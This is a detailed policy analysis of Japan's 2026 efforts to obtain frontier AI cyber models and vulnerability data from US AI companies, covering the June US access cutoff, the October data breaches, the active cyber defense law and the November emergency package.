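It is also unclear how widely the permission applied. Fifteen sectors counted as critical infrastructure, including electricity and water, but the government had not disclosed whether any company outside finance could use Mythos. Some may have had access without saying so, but coverage was probably not yet broad. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, spoke of a door having opened, and a former digital minister, Masaaki Taira, met Anthropic executives and then urged the government to find a way to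 extend coverage across critical infrastructure.

The US government helped to arrange this access, but how much it decided is unclear. Katayama thanked Bessent for the admission to Glasswing and described it as the result of their agreement three weeks earlier, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript for 3 June. OpenAI also granted access after talks between the two governments, having already given European firms similar access. Anthropic said that it had expanded Glasswing after working with several groups, including its existing partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. This suggests that the Treasury could speed up access for an ally, while the companies still chose their users and set the conditions. Ten days later the US government showed that it could also withdraw access.

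### The June cutoff

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and turned both models off for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the letter containing the order came from the Commerce Department.

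Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique it had seen amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that the few flaws found this way were minor and already known. The dispute was not about how Japan, or any other foreign member of Glasswing, had used a model.

The order did not affect all foreign members equally. It did not cover Anthropic's other models, and some early testers of Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to it. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's ENISA lost access. *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* (The Asia Business Daily) reports that South Korea's government and companies also had to halt their participation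 in Glasswing. Japan's institutions had joined in the same June expansion as ENISA, so they may well have lost access too.

On 16 June, Katayama played down the interruption, saying that a pause was "not necessarily a major issue" because testing in Japan had barely begun, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. The minister worried more that three days of general availability before the order might have helped attackers, and complained that the United States had not yet given a precise official explanation. By then Katayama was bargaining with the US government as well as Anthropic over what the companies could share. The minister said Japan would be content with most-favored treatment if Washington had authority over what information the companies disclosed and how.

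Japan had a second supplier. Katayama contrasted a "Company A", which had suspended its model, with a "Company B", which was still testing with Japan under a limited release. Company B was probably OpenAI, whose chief technology officer was in Japan that day. Katayama wanted to speed up those tests. Working with a second supplier is a reasonable protection against trouble at one company, but it protects less well against a US government decision. Within weeks, the US government had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

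The US government restored access in stages. In late June Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let Anthropic release Mythos 5 again to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. These partners were organizations the US government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the ban had denied access to cyber defenders from America's international partners, the people the models were supposed to help.

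### The revised AI Basic Plan

On 19 June, a week after the order, Japan's government published a draft revision of the AI Basic Plan, its national AI strategy. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) noted that the government had adopted the first version only six months earlier. The cabinet approved the revision on 14 July. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) highlighted the revision's call to work with foreign government agencies and AI developers.

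The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) includes a brief call for "further cooperation with foreign government agencies, AI developers, and others" in a long item about YATA-Shield, for which twelve ministries and agencies share responsibility. The cabinet did not specify what the developers should provide, by when, or to which agency.

It was more definite about using models. The government would check its critical systems for vulnerabilities with the most capable AI available. AISI would assess how well new models performed cybersecurity tasks and get more technical staff and better testing facilities. This went beyond the May outline of YATA-Shield, which had stressed audits and patching for government systems.

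The plan called for AISI to collect and share "international AI vulnerability information". This probably means weaknesses in AI models themselves, such as ways around their safeguards, because AISI's main work is evaluating models. It could also mean flaws that AI has found in ordinary software, in which case it may be a forerunner of the November request. If the first reading is right, the cabinet still had no explicit policy of asking US companies for lists of software flaws less than four months before Japan said it would seek them.

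On 31 July the government's cybersecurity headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, made YATA-Shield one of its two priorities for the fiscal year, according to Shimizu and Ishikawa (2026), in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*. The headquarters also adopted common security standards for critical infrastructure, to take effect in October, and set the number of sectors at 16. Ministries would have to identify the operators covered by the standards, whom earlier plans had not named. That would make it easier to work out who should receive a warning about a particular flaw.

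### Dependence on foreign AI

The cabinet wrote in the same plan that Japan must avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company". The June cutoff is an obvious example of this risk, but the concern predates it. On 19 May, more than three weeks before the order, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) proposed a shift from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty". The cabinet used the second term to mean being able to choose and run trustworthy AI whenever Japan needs it, for example by managing several models at once. A government can buy American models and still be sovereign in this sense if it has alternatives.

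In August, government experts discussing national security policy warned that a foreign supplier might suspend its service or that sensitive data might be extracted through it. They also urged the government to secure continuous access and strengthen domestic development, according to the OECD's *Japan Assesses Risks of Relying on Foreign AI for National Security*. The entry is a brief AI-generated summary that names none of the experts, so it is weak evidence of how serious they thought the risks were or how widely they agreed.

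The first warning was hard to dispute after June, but Japan seems to have had no comparable model of its own. In May, Katayama named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as developers whose AI could find flaws almost instantly. The minister thought that China might catch up within six months to a year and did not mention a Japanese company. Even a project to build defensive AI in Japan, involving SoftBank founder Masayoshi Son, was a joint effort with OpenAI. Banks were also deepening their ties with American suppliers. In August, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) described them as working with Google and Anthropic to put advanced models to use.

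Refusing foreign models in the meantime would have left Japanese defenders with weaker tools than American defenders and probably some attackers. That was a good reason to use them, but not to go without a fallback. A domestic model would not need to match Mythos to be useful, since Anthropic's scanning tool had worked well with a weaker, public model. If a downloadable model as good as Mythos appeared, as the LDP forecast, attackers could download it too, but the government could also run it on its own computers, where no foreign company or government could switch it off.

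Using a model to search a system for flaws puts data at risk because the model processes the system's code and lists its weak points. This is among the most sensitive information a ministry or bank holds. The NCO had warned operators in May to guard against leaks and against suppliers using their data to train models. Anthropic, for example, kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. The reason was sensible, but a Japanese agency using such a service would leave a record of its weaknesses with a foreign firm for a month.

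Vulnerability data mostly goes from the company to the Japanese government, and nobody in Japan has to upload code to receive it. The company could still stop sending new data, either by its own choice or because the US government told it to.

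## October 2026: a wave of data breaches in Japan

By October 2026, cyberattacks were frightening ordinary people in Japan. Constituents asked Masaaki Taira, who leads the LDP's cybersecurity headquarters, whether the money in their bank accounts was safe. Taira thought it basically was, but he told Kuramae and Ito (蔵前・伊藤, 2026) in *【平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く（下）】* that the situation resembled the early days of Covid-19 or the aftermath of a major earthquake.

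There is no exact count of the attacks. The best available figure is from ABC News, which reported on 6 November that "dozens of companies and government agencies" had suffered break-ins and leaks of client data. The government probably had no complete count either, since most companies were not legally required to report attacks to it.

IPA's cybersecurity consultation desk handled 309 cases between July and September 2026, up from 162 in the same months of 2025, according to Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) in *サイバー対策の関係閣僚会議が初会合*. But that was only seven more than in the previous quarter, and the figures end before October. The desk opened only in April 2025, so some of the growth may be because more people had heard of it.

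### The GMO breach

The breach that got the most attention was at GMO Internet Group, a Tokyo company that sells internet services, including cybersecurity. Attackers broke into its Onamae.com Desktop Cloud, which rents servers to customers for foreign-exchange margin trading (trading currencies with borrowed money). Some customers kept their trading account logins on these servers, so an attacker who got into a server could also reach those customers' money at other companies.

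The attackers got in on 5 August and GMO noticed on 20 October, almost eleven weeks later, according to press reports collected in セカヤサAIブログ's *お名前.com デスクトップクラウド事案の概要と評価* (2026). GMO had started looking on 19 October, after receiving an inquiry. It found malicious programs on some customers' servers and began shutting down every server in the service at 4 a.m. on 21 October.

Unauthorized access to GMO Internet Group's Onamae.com Desktop Cloud may have affected 26,739 servers, according to FinWave Japan's *GMOインターネットグループ、「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」で不正アクセス 26,739件のサーバーに影響の可能性* (2026). ABC News' *Japanese online service company GMO apologizes for security breaches and promises compensation* (2026) refers to more than 26,000 "cases", but the figure counts servers. GMO had not confirmed a theft from each server, and the number of people affected could be higher or lower than the number of servers.

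GMO took several days to establish what the attackers had taken. On 21 October it had not confirmed any leak of customers' personal information. The next day it said that attackers might have taken and used trading-account logins, and on 24 October it confirmed that customer information had leaked. Some customers had reported trades they did not recognize. One told Jiji Press of losing 4.3 million yen overnight, but GMO had not published a total for such losses. GMO said it kept no payment card data on the servers.

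The attackers emailed a demand for about 8 billion yen on 21 October, according to GMOインターネットグループ's *【重要】「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」への不正アクセスに関する現在の対応について（第8報）* (2026). GMO went to the police the next day. It refused to pay because paying would not guarantee that the attackers would delete the data or stop using it. Jiji Press' *GMO Internet Chief Admits Security Flaws over Unauthorized Access* (2026) gives the demand as $50 million and reports that GMO made it public on 26 October.

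The attackers then threatened that at noon on 27 October they would publish customers' information and launch a ransomware attack, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. That morning GMO told customers to back up their computers, disconnect them from the network, switch them off and unplug them. GMO employees had been traveling around the country to collect customers' machines for its security team to check for malware. The security firm Trend Micro and some AI companies that GMO did not name had offered to help.

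Later that day GMO confirmed that the attackers had published information that appeared to concern its customers. The attackers' website lost its domain name at about 4 a.m. on 28 October, which made the data harder to find but did not recover it.

GMO promised 5,000 yen to every customer, affected or not, and said it would cover realized losses from fraudulent trades. Customers whose information was published could receive up to 3 million yen more each time. On 13 November, Nippon.com's *GMO Cyberattack Impact Estimated at 3.05 B. Yen* (2026) put the impact of the attack at 3.05 billion yen, well under half of what the attackers had demanded.

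As of 2 November, GMO had not published how the attackers got in or which flaw they used. It admitted that a security expert at a group company had raised concerns in April 2024, which GMO believed emergency maintenance had resolved. Masatoshi Kumagai, the chairman and chief executive, said the company had moved cautiously because it was weighing the effect on the service's availability and other priorities, according to *GMO熊谷代表「社内ホワイトハッカーが事前に指摘」も対策遅れ、国に「能動的サイバー防御」要請* (岡田, 2026). Kumagai later took a 30% pay cut for three months.

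Some Japanese news reports linked the break-in to the weakness found in 2024, but GMO had not confirmed this. If the reports were right, vulnerability data from a US AI company would not have helped, because GMO had known about the problem for more than two years. If the attackers used an unknown flaw in another company's software, an early warning might have helped, but only if the AI company had found the same flaw and GMO had acted on the warning.

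### Other breaches

On 2 November, Okada (2026) reported another leak at a GMO-affiliated service in *ロゴ画像用の公開領域に顧客ファイルも保存 GMO系シングルサインオン、4.5万人分漏えい*. The service, which provides single sign-on (one login for many applications), had leaked data on 45,000 people. Its designers had put temporary files containing customer information in the same public storage area as logo images, and outsiders could retrieve the files without an exploit for about nine years. This mistake would be unlikely to appear on a list of flaws in widely used software because it was in how one company had built its own service.

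Park24, a parking company, was also compensating customers by 28 October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Japan Cyberattacks* (2026).

The help Japan later sought is more relevant to a breach that KDDI, one of Japan's largest telecommunications companies, announced in July. KDDI ran a mail system for internet providers, and attackers exploited a flaw in third-party software that the system used. On 10 July one of the providers, KDDIウェブコミュニケーションズ, announced in *CPI メールサービスにおける不正アクセスのご報告* (2026) that some of its customers' mail account information had leaked. An early warning could have helped if the software's maker had not yet released a patch, but if a patch was already available, KDDI only needed to install it.

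There is no evidence that the PHP flaws caused any of the large leaks in October.

### How much of the wave was due to AI?

On 6 November, Prime Minister Takaichi spoke of an era of AI-generated attacks, and there is some evidence that attackers in Japan were using AI. Akinai noted that by 25 October JPCERT/CC had added attacks that abuse AI penetration-testing tools to its warning about the run of break-ins. Penetration testers use such tools to find a system's weak points with its owner's permission, but criminals can use them without it. In November, *Cyberattacks Are Skyrocketing in Japan as Researchers Trace AI-Assisted Intrusions* (Gooding, 2026) reported that researchers had uncovered AI-assisted intrusions during what it called a record surge.

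This suggests that AI played a part in some attacks. It doesn't establish how many, or whether the attackers would have failed without it.

It also matters what the attackers used AI for. An attacker with a strong enough model could find a flaw that nobody else knows about, as Mythos did in OpenBSD. A much weaker model could help an attacker try known weaknesses against thousands of targets. Penetration-testing tools are well suited to this second use and take little skill to run, which would fit Taira's warning, in the same series of interviews, that anyone can now become a hacker. If AI mostly helped in this second way, it made the attacks worse without making early data on unknown flaws much more useful, because defenders can usually fix known weaknesses already.

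Attacks were also rising long before any of these models existed. Sensors run by NICT, a government research institute, recorded about 63 billion packets (small units of internet data) of attack-related traffic in 2015 and 686 billion in 2024, according to the NCO's guide to the active cyber defense law, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025). That tenfold rise had causes other than these models. Much of this traffic is probing that never leads to a break-in, so the counts are a poor measure of damage.

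The software engineer Jxck (2026), in *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身*, argued that many of the attacks looked unsurprising on close inspection. Design mistakes and outdated software stood out among the causes. Jxck accepted that some attacks probably needed AI, such as one on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but did not think most of the known cases were like that. This is one engineer's impression, without a count of cases, but it fits the two GMO services, where the company had either received a warning or made an obvious mistake.

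There seems to be no public count of the breaches that involved a previously unknown flaw. None of the leaks described here has been confirmed to involve one, though the KDDI breach may have, and the main GMO breach could turn out to have done so. More cases may emerge, because investigations take months and victims often don't publish the cause. But on the evidence available by early November, early access to vulnerability data would have prevented few, if any, of the leaks that had alarmed the public.

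Access to a capable model might have helped more. A company could have used one to check its storage settings, and the model might well have found customer files in a public folder. But this only works if the company acts on the result, and at GMO's desktop service a human expert had already warned about the problem.

### The active cyber defense law

The main parts of Japan's new law for dealing with such attacks took effect the same month. Parliament passed the law on 16 May 2025 as two acts. One covers cooperation with companies and the use of communications data, and the other covers police and military action against attackers' servers. The NCO's guide describes both acts.

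The reporting duty began on 1 October 2026 and covers 258 operators of core infrastructure, such as electricity, railways and finance. An operator must tell its ministry and the prime minister when it learns of an attack on an important system, or of certain events that could lead to one, and must give details within 30 days. An operator that fails to report and then ignores an order to do so faces a fine of up to 2 million yen. That is a small sum for a bank or power company, so the fine probably won't change how they behave very much.

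The list of operators is narrower than the list of critical infrastructure in Project YATA-Shield. In July 2025 it had 257 members, including 64 in finance and 48 in electricity, but only ten in telecommunications and five railways. It had no category for hospitals. The LDP's cybersecurity headquarters complained on 20 October that attackers were breaking into many companies that held large amounts of important information but faced no such strict legal requirements. The duty therefore did not cover many of the October breaches.

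Operators must also tell their ministries which products they use in their most important systems, and the ministries pass this information on to the prime minister. This could make vulnerability data much more useful. If an AI company warned Japan about a flaw in a database product, officials could look up which power companies and banks used it and contact only them. Without this information, they would have to either warn nobody or warn everyone, which would reveal the flaw to far more people.

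#### Sharing information about flaws

The law created a council through which the government can share confidential information with companies. Infrastructure operators and technology suppliers join voluntarily, and the government can ask them for information in return. A member or official who leaks or misuses a secret faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen. The council replaced an older one with weaker powers.

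The government can combine incident reports with other information, including from foreign governments, and prepare different versions of its analysis. It may give council members secrets that it leaves out of its public warnings. Japan therefore had a legal way to tell operators that had joined the council about a flaw before its publication, with some protection against leaks.

Article 42 covers flaws in products used for important systems. When the prime minister and the minister responsible for the product's industry learn of a flaw, they may tell the supplier (the maker, importer, seller or provider) and publish advice on how to deal with it. If core infrastructure operators use the product in important systems, the minister may ask the supplier to take the steps needed to prevent damage. The penalties in the NCO's guide do not cover a supplier that refuses this request.

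These provisions apply once the government knows about a flaw. The guide does not require whoever found it, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to tell the government. So Japan could not simply use the new law to obtain the US companies' findings, and would have to ask for them.

#### Communications data

The law lets the government collect communications data to trace attacks, either by agreement with an infrastructure operator or, if an independent commission approves, without consent. Without consent, it can collect traffic between Japan and other countries, as well as traffic between foreign countries that passes through Japan. According to the guide, over 99% of attack traffic comes from foreign addresses, but attackers often route their traffic through hijacked machines, so the address does not reveal where they are.

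A computer automatically selects technical data linked to suspected attacks, such as internet addresses and commands sent to hijacked machines, and immediately deletes the rest. Officials may not read the text or subject line of an email. The lower house added a clause that limits the use of the law's powers to the minimum necessary and forbids undue restrictions on the secrecy of communications. The prime minister appoints the commission's chair and four members with the consent of both houses of parliament. The commission reports to parliament on how often it approves collection.

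#### Action against attackers' servers

The most unusual power is what the government calls "access and neutralization". If police find a server taking part in an attack that could cause serious harm, and the matter is urgent, specially appointed officers can order the server's administrator to act or break in and disable the attack themselves. They normally need the commission's approval beforehand, but can inform it afterward if there is no time. If the server may be abroad, only National Police Agency officers can act, and they must consult the foreign minister first.

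The prime minister can also order the Self-Defense Forces to act with the police against a particularly sophisticated and organized attack from abroad, if the military has skills or information needed to counter it. The United States took similar action in 2024 against a network of hijacked routers used by the hacking group Volt Typhoon.

In the procedure the guide describes, officers log in to the server remotely, for example by exploiting one of its vulnerabilities, then look for the attack program and stop it, delete it, or change the settings to lock the attacker out. According to the guide, most hijacked servers probably have a way in already, since the attacker must have used one. But the procedure still gives the government a use for vulnerabilities other than fixing them, which an AI company might want to consider before handing over a list of unpatched flaws.

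On 24 October, GMO asked the government to use its active cyber defense powers, which had taken effect a few weeks earlier. The government declined to comment on the case, so it is not known whether it used them. Japanese newspapers reported that on 27 October the communications ministry asked telecommunications companies to block the attackers' website, but the companies would not say whether they had done so. Disabling a server can stop an attack in progress but cannot recover data that the attackers have copied elsewhere.

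#### Which parts are in force

The law's provisions take effect by several deadlines, counted from its promulgation on 23 May 2025, so reports that the law "took effect in October" are only partly right.

| Part of the law | Deadline to take effect | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganized cybersecurity headquarters and new Cabinet post for cybersecurity | November 2025 | In force |
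| Independent commission | May 2026 | Deadline passed |
| Incident reporting | November 2026 | In force since 1 October |
| Council and provisions on vulnerabilities | November 2026 | In force, as main parts of the law |
| Action against attackers' servers | Same day as the main parts | In force since October |
| Use of communications data | November 2027, with some exceptions | Probably not fully in force |

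Communications data is meant to help the government find the servers that attackers use. Until the government can collect this data fully, it depends more on victims, allies and security companies to tell it where to act.

### The ministers' meeting of 26 October

On the morning of 26 October, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara announced that ministers would meet at six that evening to discuss the attacks. It was the first meeting of a new ministerial group on cybersecurity. Akinai lists nine members, including Takaichi, Kihara, Katayama, the industry minister Akazawa, and Toshiharu Furukawa, who was now minister for both digital affairs and cybersecurity. The others were responsible for the police, communications, transport and defense.

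Takaichi told Furukawa to bring more security companies into the new council. All ministers were to quickly collect information from companies that had suffered attacks, including those outside critical infrastructure, and send it to the NCO. This was meant to cover companies that the reporting duty had missed, but those companies had no obligation to answer.

The prime minister also ordered more help for victims. Companies were to get support whether they first contacted IPA, the police or a local authority. Akazawa was to expand a small-business security service, which about 10,900 companies had adopted by March. The government would consider every option against attackers, including the new power to disable their servers.

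Two of the instructions were about finding flaws, and both moved existing plans earlier. One plan was for skilled testers working with IPA to simulate attacks, and the other was for ministries to check their own systems with advanced AI. Both plans required access to capable models. Akinai's detailed account of the instructions does not mention asking AI companies for flaws they had already found.

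Many of the instructions followed proposals that the LDP had delivered to Takaichi three days earlier. The party had also wanted the prime minister's office to run a cyber response headquarters, as governments do for natural disasters, but Takaichi did not mention one. The prime minister also gave no budgets or deadlines for most of the work. Ministers were to settle these quickly, and Takaichi promised an emergency package by the end of the following week.

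## November 2026: Japan asks for vulnerability data and adopts an emergency package

Around 4 November, iTnews reported that Japan would seek early access to vulnerability data from US AI companies. Early the next morning, 东方财富网 carried an unsourced two-sentence item from the Chinese newswire Cailianshe. Japan reportedly wanted US technology companies to share undisclosed software flaws because the risk was rising, and ministers could publish an emergency plan as soon as that Friday.

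That afternoon in Japan, Jiji Press's *「サイバー救援隊」創設へ* (2026) gave a fuller account, describing an outline of the government's draft package. One of the draft's goals was to deepen cooperation with advanced AI companies and obtain vulnerability information before it was published. This goal came under the second of the package's four pillars, which covers collecting information and investigating attacks.

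In this account, the request was a line in a draft plan, and Jiji Press did not attribute it to any minister. Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara discussed the package at a press conference that day, but the remark Jiji Press quoted was about making Japan one of the world's most resilient societies against cyberattacks and did not mention AI companies. Neither Jiji Press nor Cailianshe described a letter to or meeting with a company, so it is unclear whether anyone had yet made the request to the companies directly.

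### What the request covered

Jiji Press referred only to "advanced AI companies", without giving names or nationalities. iTnews specified US AI companies, while Cailianshe's "technology companies" could also include software makers such as Microsoft. The difference matters because software makers mostly know about flaws in their own products, while Anthropic and OpenAI have information about flaws in thousands of products made by others. The request was most likely aimed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, since Japanese institutions were already dealing with all three.

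The draft asked for information about flaws, not for model access, which the government and some banks had had since June. Jiji Press did not report how much detail Japan wanted about each flaw. An operator could protect itself with just the name of the affected product and a way to reduce the risk. A full technical description would help an operator look for signs of a break-in, but would also help anyone who stole it write an exploit.

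The draft did not define "early" either, as far as Jiji Press reported it. Information can reach a government before publication at several different points:

- **Just before the patch comes out.** PHP's developers gave their October fix to distributors in confidence at this stage. A government on the same list would gain days at most.
- **When the AI company reports the flaw to the software's maker.** This could give a government up to 90 days' notice under Anthropic's current deadline, but only about 30 for serious flaws reported from January 2027.
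- **When the AI company confirms the flaw, before the maker has heard of it.** A government would then know about the flaw before the only people who could fix it.

Japan probably didn't mean the last of these, but the reported wording doesn't rule it out. The wording also covers some flaws that already have patches, since Anthropic normally withholds full technical details for several weeks after a fix. Sharing those details would be a much smaller step than sharing zero-days.

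It is also unclear who was supposed to use the information. Since the goal was in the pillar on collecting information, the government would probably receive it first, most likely through the NCO. Whether the NCO could pass it to a bank or a power company would depend on the AI companies' terms.

A US AI company that found a flaw in a Japanese product could already report it through IPA and JPCERT/CC. But their scheme is meant to get flaws repaired, and it does little for foreign products, because a US company will usually report flaws in them directly to the makers. The request would therefore make the most difference for foreign software that Japan uses.

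The government's outline said basic security had been inadequate in many of the recent leaks, and that AI now let attackers exploit such gaps quickly and on a large scale, according to Jiji Press. On 5 November the NCO also warned companies that run websites and mobile apps to maintain basic security. It cited poor security during app development as one cause of the leaks, according to すまほん!!'s *AIにはAIで対抗を。日本政府が推奨、サイバー攻撃「緊急対策パッケージ」* (2026). The request for unpublished flaws therefore makes more sense as preparation for future attacks than as a remedy for the ones in October.

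### Whether the request survived

The ministers met at 5:15 p.m. on 6 November and adopted the package. 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026) reported that the package's text was not yet on the relevant government websites at midday on 7 November. The government had published a full version and a summary by 19 November, when Jxck explained the package on a blog.

Takaichi's closing remarks at the meeting, published by the Prime Minister's Office (2026) in *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議*, do not mention AI companies or unpublished flaws. Jxck's explanation does not mention the request either. It describes the second pillar as a system for sharing information about vulnerabilities and attacks between organizations. The information would come from security companies and cloud providers that joined the new council, from victims' reports and from other private companies. But Jxck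 covers this pillar in only a few lines and quotes none of its text, so the omission is weak evidence that ministers dropped the goal.

According to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, a "top gun" team of security experts would cooperate with "technology companies and advanced AI developers of friendly nations" to keep Japan's expertise up to date. This is a much vaguer aim than obtaining unpublished flaws, and the team could achieve it through training or model access alone. It is probably a separate provision rather than a softened version of the request, since Jiji Press placed the team in the first pillar and the goal of obtaining vulnerability data in the second.

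The final package probably includes the request in some form. Ministers adopted the package only a day after Jiji Press described the draft, and none of these accounts mentions a dispute over the request or a decision to remove it. But they don't establish the final wording, which could matter. A commitment to "obtain" unpublished flaws would give officials a specific goal in negotiations, whereas they could fulfil a commitment to "cooperate" by holding occasional meetings.

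These accounts describe no binding obligation on the companies. The package sets tasks for Japanese ministries, and a US company can decline to help them. Article 42 of the active cyber defense law doesn't require the companies to help either. It only requires suppliers to make an effort to comply with the government's requests, as 日本時事新聞 points out, and an AI company that finds a flaw in somebody else's product doesn't seem to count as a supplier.

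### The four pillars

The first pillar is thorough basic security, with AI as an aid. It includes a request that organizations delete personal information they do not need, so that there is less to steal. Japan's privacy regulator also aims to revise its security guidelines by January 2027. The pillar's other measures are earlier checks of government systems, support for local governments and work by AISI. Jxck agreed with putting the basics first.

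The second pillar covers information gathering, criminal investigation and analysis. IPA and NICT would work together on the analysis. On the day of the meeting, the head of the National Police Agency ordered a joint investigation into large personal data leaks confirmed since 1 January 2026 in which intruders used advanced techniques. すまほん!! reported that the police set up the investigation's headquarters in the cyber investigation unit of the Kanto regional bureau.

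The third pillar covers responses to attacks, including more strategic use of the new power to disable attackers' servers. The government would also give companies tools and manuals for threat hunting, or searching a network for intruders who have not set off an alarm. According to Jxck, the pillar also calls for Japan to build personal relationships with allied and like-minded countries through conferences and exercises, which could lead to joint investigations. These relationships could help Japan learn from other governments about attacks, but the provision does not commit any of those governments to getting vulnerability data from their AI companies.

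The fourth pillar is help for victims. Companies can go to the police, IPA or sector-specific contact points, and individuals can start with their local consumer center. A government website that brings these contacts together opened on 30 October, before the package was ready.

The package also created several teams, most of which had only provisional names. Jiji Press and Jxck describe them as follows.

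| Team | Where it sits | Planned start | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top gun team | IPA, under the economy ministry | During November 2026 | Test systems with simulated attacks and AI |
| Outreach team | NCO | During November 2026 | Warn organizations that may be attacked |
| Public-private cyber rescue team | Experts from government and companies | By March 2027 | Help victims with their first response, if they ask and the case is urgent |
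| Joint response team | NCO, ministries, police and military | Not given | Help with serious attacks, especially those affecting national security |
| Fast Forensic Force | Police | Not given | Preserve logs and other evidence soon after an attack |

Jxck complained that several of the teams sounded alike and that nobody outside the government could yet tell what skills they would have or how far their help would go. The last three teams start work after an attack, so early vulnerability data would mostly help the top gun team, the outreach team and the NCO itself, which can act before one.

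### Who would receive and use the data

#### The top gun team

Industry minister Akazawa had announced plans for the top gun team in October. The package gave the team four jobs, which Jxck quotes in full. The team would carry out penetration tests, train people at security companies to do the same, give those companies an environment for testing with AI, and develop the tools the tests need. IPA would set up the advanced AI for the team. The security companies would then support private businesses, which makes sense because one team at IPA could test only a small fraction of the country's systems.

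For most of this work, model access is more useful than vulnerability data. A tester examines a particular organization's systems, where the weak point may be a bad setting or a forgotten server that no US AI company could know about. Data on unpublished flaws would still help, because a team that knew of a serious flaw in a widely used product could check whether a client was running that product and suggest a temporary safeguard.

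The government promised to pay attention to the trustworthiness of the team's members, which would be necessary if the team handled unpublished flaws. The team's links with private security companies would make trustworthiness harder to ensure. The team could train those companies without sharing such flaws with them, but the accounts of the package do not cover what limits the government would set on sharing.

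The team could also produce its own vulnerability data. If it found an unknown flaw in a commercial product during a test, it could report the flaw through IPA's existing scheme.

#### The National Cybersecurity Office

The NCO is the most natural recipient for data from AI companies. It already collects reports of attacks, and the package gives it the leading role in bringing together information from security companies, cloud providers and victims. A warning about an unpublished flaw would be more useful if the NCO could compare it with this information. For example, if several companies had reported odd behavior in the same product, the flaw could explain it.

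Core infrastructure operators must submit product lists, which the NCO could also use to work out whom to warn, but these lists cover only about 258 operators. The NCO would have no comparable record of the software used by thousands of other companies that hold large amounts of personal data.

#### The outreach team

Of the measures in the package, the NCO's new outreach team comes closest to acting on an early warning. It would study current attacks and look for signs of advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that try to stay inside a network for a long time. It would then contact organizations that might be targets and urge them to protect themselves.

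As described, the team's work starts from information about attackers, such as which groups are active and what they are after. To use vulnerability data, it would instead have to find the organizations that run a given product, including many that no attacker has yet shown interest in. For a power company, the team could use the operators' product lists, but for a company like GMO it might have to ask the company or search the internet for exposed systems. Neither Jiji Press nor Jxck mentions such searches among the team's tasks.

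### What the 10 billion yen pays for

On the morning of 6 November, the cabinet approved 9.96 billion yen for the package from the reserve fund for unforeseen needs. 日本時事新聞 gives the breakdown.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Police Agency | 4.12 billion yen | Cybersecurity equipment and related costs |
| Digital Agency | 3.80 billion yen | Stronger security for its own systems |
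| Cabinet Secretariat | 2.04 billion yen | AI checks for vulnerabilities in important government systems |

ABC News describes the measures as a 10 billion yen package, and *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) likewise gives its size as $63 million. That amount covers only what the government needed immediately. Takaichi told the finance minister and others to keep working on funding for the whole package, and the government had not published a total. The reserve fund still held about 699 billion yen.

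The largest item in the police budget was 1.58 billion yen for software licenses. The police also planned to spend 1.19 billion yen on equipment, 905 million on computers and other terminals, and 204 million on training. About nine-tenths of the Digital Agency's share was for the Government Solution Service, a shared computing service for ministries that had suffered unauthorized access.

The Cabinet Secretariat, which includes the NCO, listed its 2.04 billion yen under license fees and similar costs. Most of this money will probably pay for AI models and the software around them. If so, the spending supports model access, and none of the three items is specifically for receiving vulnerability data. The data might cost Japan little or nothing, but the government would need staff to assess each warning and contact the affected organizations. The published breakdown has no separate item for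 this staff.

### Takaichi's instructions

At the end of the meeting, Takaichi told Furukawa, the cybersecurity minister, to consider amending the active cyber defense law so the government could gather more information about attacks on Japan. The law's main parts had been in force for five weeks. Its chapters on communications data, which contain one of its most important powers, were not due to take effect until 22 November 2027, and the law provides for a review about three years after that.

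One possible change would let the NCO detect and analyze suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already could for government agencies and certain other bodies. Takaichi told Furukawa to look at how other major countries do this, but did not specify what traffic the NCO would see or whether companies would have to agree. The question is sensitive in Japan because the constitution protects the secrecy of communications.

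Takaichi also wanted operators of core infrastructure to report attacks to the NCO much faster, within a few hours if possible and on the same day at the latest. The existing rules require them to report what they know "promptly" after noticing an attack and to file another report within 30 days. The rules do not define "promptly" in hours.

This was a target, not yet a legal deadline. Takaichi asked ministers to "aim for" it and did not say clearly whether they should write a specific time limit into the rules. A 日本時事新聞 commentary argued that they should, since operators could otherwise interpret "promptly" differently. A firm deadline for the first report seems reasonable because an operator has to include only what it already knows and can finish investigating later.

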